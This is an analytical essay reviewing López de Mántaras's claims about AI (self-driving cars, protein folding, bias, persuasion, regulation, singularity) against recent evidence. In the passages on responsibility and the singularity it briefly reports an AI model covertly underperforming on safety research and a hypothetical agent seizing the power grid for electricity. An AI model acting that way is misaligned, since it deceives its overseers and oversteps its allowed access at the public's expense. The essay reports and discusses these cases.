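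Chapter 14 of the book is about driverless cars, and its title compares them to KITT, the talking car in the television series *Knight Rider*. In the slides, López de Mántaras lists driver assistance and "level 3" vehicles, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a person ready to take over. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel and give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than for comparable human drivers. Waymo has an obvious interest in such a comparison, but the analysis covers too many miles to be considered a case report.

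The same article describes a failure that fits the book's argument. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction. One tried to get around the highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, though a human driver would know what a row of police cars means even without having seen that roadblock before. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets. The company says nobody was hurt.

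In *¿Qué es la inteligencia artificial?*, López de Mántaras and Brunet (2024) claim that AI systems cannot deal with unforeseen situations because they lack common sense. This claim is too strong, since self-driving cars have coped with millions of miles of city traffic, where unforeseen things happen all the time. It would be fairer to say that the cars handle most surprises but occasionally fail at one that would not trouble a person.

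López de Mántaras describes the prediction of protein structure, the subject of chapter 34, as "largely solved", which is about right. It has become a routine tool. In 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for 98.5% of human proteins, and in 2024 two of its researchers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, and in the 2021 release it rated its predictions as confident for 58% of the amino acids, the links in the protein chain. Some of the rest belong to stretches that have no fixed shape.

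López de Mántaras is less careful with AlphaMissense, a related program, which he credits with identifying 89% of the key mutations that can cause disease. The program sorted 89% of the 71 million possible single-letter DNA changes of one type into probably harmful and probably harmless, and put only about a third of the 71 million in the harmful group. These are predictions, and doctors have confirmed the effects of very few of them.

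The most progress has been in mathematics. In chapter 62, "Refuting mathematical conjectures", the slides mention a few successes, such as the Robbins conjecture in algebra, which a computer program proved in the 1990s. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof was in a form a computer could check, and that researchers found simpler versions within days. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed the next month. This conjecture from 1859 is about how the prime numbers are distributed, and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

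These results are also relevant to the chess openings. The counterfactual test is meant to give a model a problem whose answer it can't have read. An unsolved conjecture meets that condition better than any chess variant, because nobody had written down the answer. A model may well combine methods from papers it has read, as mathematicians do, but that is a kind of reasoning, even without anything López de Mántaras would call comprehension.

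The gains extend across many subjects. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model answered 8% correctly. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which was allowed to use tools, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, a single system that does this well across so many fields is hard to describe as specific AI, the label that López de Mántaras gives to every success on his list.

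### Where a narrower claim still holds

López de Mántaras and Brunet also say that AI systems cannot learn from experience, and recent evidence is more favorable to this claim. Epoch AI had three leading models of 2026 play part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a cooperative card game that takes people dozens of sessions to master. The researchers gave each model the rules, a list of the cards and a map, and encouraged it to take notes and learn from its mistakes. After as many as thirty games, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had barely improved and remained far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21. Stronger models have come out since. The result also challenges López de Mántaras's preface, which treats games with fixed rules as the part of the problem that AI has already solved.

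His point about robots is harder to assess from test scores, because SimpleBench and Humanity's Last Exam do not test physical skills. Waymo's cars are robots of a kind, and they work in public, but roads have lanes, signs and a highway code, and the company chooses where its cars may go. A home has none of these advantages. The driving record therefore shows that a machine can act safely in a partly restricted setting, which falls short of the standard set in the preface.

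Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. This distinction is better than the book's contrast between what looks hard to people and what looks easy. Developers can train a model on millions of problems when a computer can check each answer, as with a proof or a program, but nobody can check automatically whether a model gave wise advice or ran a project well. Almost all the impressive scores since the book came out are for tasks with verifiable answers, partly because those are easy to score. The scores can therefore show that López de Mántaras underestimated AI on such tasks, but not how far he was wrong about the rest.

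## Risks, ethics and regulation

Chapters 76 to 94 of the book cover the harm AI can do and the rules that might limit it. Much of this harm does not depend on how close AI is to general intelligence, so López de Mántaras's claims about it could hold even if he is wrong about that distance. In the contents list, the chapters on social impact include "Geopolitical risks", "Democracy in danger" and "Redefining work". Two more are called "Ubiquitous algorithms", one subtitled "we see what Facebook wants us to see" and the other with the same subtitle about Google. The chapters on ethics and regulation include "Biased and opaque algorithms", "Robots with a licence to kill" and "The Barcelona Declaration". Two of the titles refer to Frankenstein, including one in which the doctor is at fault.

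None of the chapter titles in these two parts mentions superintelligence or AI's energy use. Superintelligence has its own chapter, number 99, among the great challenges. Energy use is missing from the titles although López de Mántaras puts "unsustainable" energy consumption first in the list of challenges in his 2024 slides. He has argued about most of these subjects elsewhere, in articles, talks and interviews from 2018 to 2026.

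### Falsehood and bias

In his 2023 interview with Terminàlia, López de Mántaras said that bad data still produce bad results in language models. He said their answers are still biased about gender and race and contain many factual errors. Developers add filters by hand to catch the worst answers, but he called these filters patches that can never solve the problem, which he attributed to the models' complete lack of understanding of language. He cited an evaluation in which doctors asked GPT-4 the same question several times over several days. The answers varied a great deal, and only 41% matched the accepted medical answers.

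His explanation works better for falsehood than for bias. A model trained to continue a text plausibly can easily produce a plausible falsehood. But people understand language and are often prejudiced, so understanding alone would not remove a machine's bias. Developers also have a remedy other than filters. They train models further on people's ratings of their answers, which changes the model itself but does not remove every bias.

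López de Mántaras gives a better account of bias in an interview from the Covid-19 pandemic, barcelona.cat's *A good artificial intelligence system would anticipate the outbreak*. His example is a program that advised American judges on parole by estimating how likely a prisoner was to reoffend. It discriminated against African Americans because its training data was biased against them. When one prisoner appealed and asked why parole had been refused, nobody could explain. López de Mántaras does not oppose such programs, but he wants algorithms to go through a kind of roadworthiness test before they go on the market, in which someone looks for biases and works out whether they can be corrected.

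According to López de Mántaras, the prisoner won. He names neither the prisoner nor the program, and the defendant lost the best-known American case about such a score. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis, who had objected that a judge used a secret risk score from a program called COMPAS in sentencing him. The same year, ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

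Both sides could be right, which makes López de Mántaras's test harder to design than he suggests. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first and 30 in the second will reoffend. A program flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who would not reoffend, or 40%. In the second it flags 30 people, including 12 of the 70 who would not reoffend, or about 17%. The program's flags are equally reliable in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that this conflict is unavoidable whenever the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes. A test can reveal the conflict, but someone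 still has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

### Can chatbots change people's minds?

López de Mántaras told Terminàlia that language models could polarise society and even endanger democracy because they produce so much disinformation. He borrows the phrase "counterfeit people" from Daniel Dennett, who used it for the products of systems like ChatGPT and thought making them should be a crime, like counterfeiting money. In his slides he also quotes Dennett's fear of "mental viruses" that destroy civilisations by destroying trust.

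Two experiments from 2026 measured how far chatbots can influence people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

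So chatbots can be very persuasive, but mainly when they argue directly. This supports López de Mántaras's general concern about manipulation, and counts against the fear that an assistant could gradually change its users' politics without their noticing. But the covert experiment, which had 3,160 participants, covered only one policy, and people who rarely raised the subject would have heard few of the arguments. A one-point shift could also decide a close election if a company did the same to millions of voters.

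The results do not fit well with López de Mántaras's explanation of the danger. He attributes disinformation to what the models lack, but a system that beats champion debaters is dangerous because it can persuade people. Even a model that made no factual errors could persuade people by choosing which true facts to mention.

### The Barcelona Declaration

López de Mántaras had been working on rules for AI well before chatbots became popular. In March 2017 he and the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels organised a debate at CosmoCaixa, a science museum in Barcelona. López de Mántaras, Sierra and Almeda recall in *IA*, an editorial from around 2020, that the debate's main result was the Barcelona Declaration on the proper development and use of AI in Europe. Chapter 94, the last in the part on ethics and regulation, is about the declaration.

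The Declaration has six headings: prudence, reliability, accountability, responsibility, constrained autonomy and the human role. In his interview with barcelona.cat, López de Mántaras says prudence means not releasing an application until its makers know its biases. Accountability means that people must be able to find out how a system reached a decision. He stresses the human role most, saying that nobody should replace a person with a machine for profit alone. He adds that people and machines together make better decisions than machines alone, as doctors have found.

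Under responsibility, the Declaration asks that people always be able to tell whether they are dealing with a human or an AI system, and to trace whoever is behind it. That was far-sighted for 2017, and the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a similar duty for chatbots. But labels may do less against manipulation than the signatories hoped, because in the experiment by Velez and colleagues it was the open persuasion that worked.

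López de Mántaras thinks responsibility lies with designers, programmers and users, and he wants science and engineering degrees to include more ethics. But Alicia Ortiz de Zárate, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid, points out in El Universal's *La IA se nos va de las manos* (2026) that the more AI agents act on their own, the harder it is to trace responsibility for their actions. Models also sometimes behave in ways that nobody designed, as OpenAI reported of one of its own models in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026).

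The law can partly avoid this problem. A manufacturer may have to pay for the harm a faulty product causes even if nobody intended the fault, and lawmakers could treat AI companies the same way. Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades* reports that three leading Spanish experts, who call recent hacks by language models "cybercrimes", similarly want developers to be directly liable.

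### Weapons and the AI Act

In their editorial, López de Mántaras and colleagues say they completely agree that letting a machine decide who lives and who dies is morally unacceptable. In his slides, he complains that the AI Act does not even mention lethal autonomous weapons.

López de Mántaras is right that the EU's AI Act has no rules on autonomous weapons, but the omission was deliberate. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's introductory text, defence is largely a matter for the member states, and international law is the better place for rules on lethal force. A ban would therefore have to come from national governments or a treaty. His complaint is better understood as a criticism of the limits of the EU's powers, though the gap will worry supporters of a ban just as much.

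López de Mántaras also needs to say more clearly which decisions his principle rules out. In his 2018 article, he agrees with Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, that no machine should make completely autonomous decisions. Yet he told barcelona.cat that fully driverless cars would save thousands of lives and that replacing the human driver makes perfect sense. Such cars constantly make decisions on their own, some of them about life and death. Perhaps he objects only to machines whose purpose is to kill, or to machines making decisions that need human wisdom, which Weizenbaum also mentioned. Either rule would allow driverless cars, but both are narrower than the ban on completely autonomous decisions that he endorses.

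He is more careful about facial recognition, which he describes in the slides as "prohibited" by the Act, in quotation marks. The quotation marks are fair because the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places but allows exceptions, such as searching for abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack.

The AI Act's strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include programs that select job applicants or help police assess whether someone will reoffend. Companies must check the training data for bias, keep technical records and ensure that a person can oversee the system. Most of these duties were to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as machinery a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's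 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The part of the law closest to López de Mántaras's roadworthiness test will therefore apply to most high-risk systems sixteen months later than planned. The amendment also tightened the law in one respect, with a ban from December 2026 on apps that create fake nude images of people.

### Work, surveillance and a few large companies

López de Mántaras expects AI to take over routine manual and intellectual work. In the interview with barcelona.cat, he says a machine can write a standard newspaper article or search legal databases to prepare a defence, but cannot do some of an electrician's jobs or many household chores. This applies the preface's contrast between hard and easy tasks to employment. His 2024 slides end with a complaint by the writer Joanna Maciejewska, who would rather have AI do her laundry and dishes so that she can make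 art than the other way round.

In the slides, López de Mántaras compares students who use ChatGPT for their work to people who cheat at solitaire, but he does not want schools to ban it. He suggests that students could use it and then criticise its answers in class, or learn to ask it more precise questions. He also recommends pen and paper, because he thinks people work out their ideas by writing and students who delegate the writing may lose some of the thinking.

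On surveillance, López de Mántaras looks for designs that keep the benefit and reduce the danger. During the pandemic, he explained that AI could detect a new outbreak weeks early by finding unusual patterns in data from phones and medical centres. But whoever held all that data in one place could also use it to spy on people or sell them things. He proposed instead leaving the data on each person's phone, which would detect nearby contacts by Bluetooth, and letting the owner decide whether to share anything. However, a voluntary system works well only if enough people join.

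In his slides, López de Mántaras writes that a handful of technology firms have too much power and that their real aim is to attract investors and raise their stock market value. Universities cannot match the companies' data, computing power or salaries, as he told barcelona.cat, so fewer independent researchers can check what the companies claim about their systems. Senén Barro, who directs the research centre CiTIUS, blames the same problem on a lack of public investment.

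### The creed of the singularity

The singularity is the supposed point when AI surpasses human intelligence and improves itself beyond human control. The title of chapter 99 calls it a "credo" (creed), which suggests a belief held on faith.

In 2018, López de Mántaras wrote that there was "little foundation" for predicting a singularity within twenty years. He argued that 90% of brain cells are glial cells rather than neurons, that glial cells also seem to play an important part in thinking, and that no artificial neural network includes them. The figure was already out of date, since Frederico Azevedo and colleagues had counted roughly equal numbers of the two kinds of cell in 2009. More importantly, the argument only works against a machine that copies the brain. AlphaFold, for example, has no equivalent of glial cells but predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist could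 unaided.

In the editorial from around 2020, López de Mántaras and colleagues call the assumptions behind the singularity "extremely improbable" but not impossible. How much to prepare for it remains an open question, since people often insure themselves against unlikely disasters. López de Mántaras was not keen on preparing at the time, and told barcelona.cat that computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for keeping control of future machines, however intelligent, bordered on science fiction. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off.

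By September 2026, a former Anthropic employee had warned that AI could cause human extinction before the end of the decade, and several heads of AI companies had called for slower development. SMC España's *Inteligencia artificial, sus ‘superpoderes’ y el relato apocalíptico* (2026) reports that, at a press briefing that month, López de Mántaras described the warnings as "marketing", "distraction" and an attempt to avoid responsibility. He argued that describing models as if they had human abilities works as advertising because it makes them seem extraordinarily advanced and powerful to investors, customers and the public.

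The argument for taking the warnings seriously depends on AI doing AI research. In *¿Hay riesgo de que la superinteligencia escape al control humano?*, Fernández (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, fear that automating AI development could speed up an intelligence explosion that people would struggle to control. Better systems would do the research faster and so produce still better systems. This process would keep accelerating only if the systems improved faster than the remaining problems got harder, and nobody knows whether they will. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

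Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants laws to slow this process down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his earlier call for a slower pace in September.

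López de Mántaras's suspicion is reasonable up to a point, though a warning can serve someone's interests and still be true. A company that warns its product may be dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful, and strict rules can keep out smaller competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" for that reason. But a company that only wanted publicity would hardly ask for the government to have the power to stop its work. The marketing explanation fits Hinton and Bengio even less well, since Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers and Bengio has spent most of his career at a university.

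A better reply for López de Mántaras is that AI can already do harm without superintelligence. A biased parole program can keep someone in prison today, and he thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from such cases. Some dangers fall between these present harms and those that would require superintelligence. Nuria Oliver, who directs the AI research foundation ELLIS Alicante and also spoke at the briefing, gave an example in an article by the news agency EFE, republished by El Universal. She said an AI agent might take over the power grid because it needs a lot of electricity for a task. Such an agent would have to be good enough at breaking into computers, but not cleverer than people in general.

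At the briefing, López de Mántaras said that slowing AI down was not enough. He wants to redirect it towards systems that are "much more specific", more transparent and easier to control, like AlphaFold rather than ChatGPT. Testers can check a system more thoroughly when they know exactly what it is for. But the parole program, face-recognition cameras and many autonomous weapons are specific AI too. Narrow systems can do great harm when people choose the wrong task for them, so they would still need the outside tests that both he and Amodei want.
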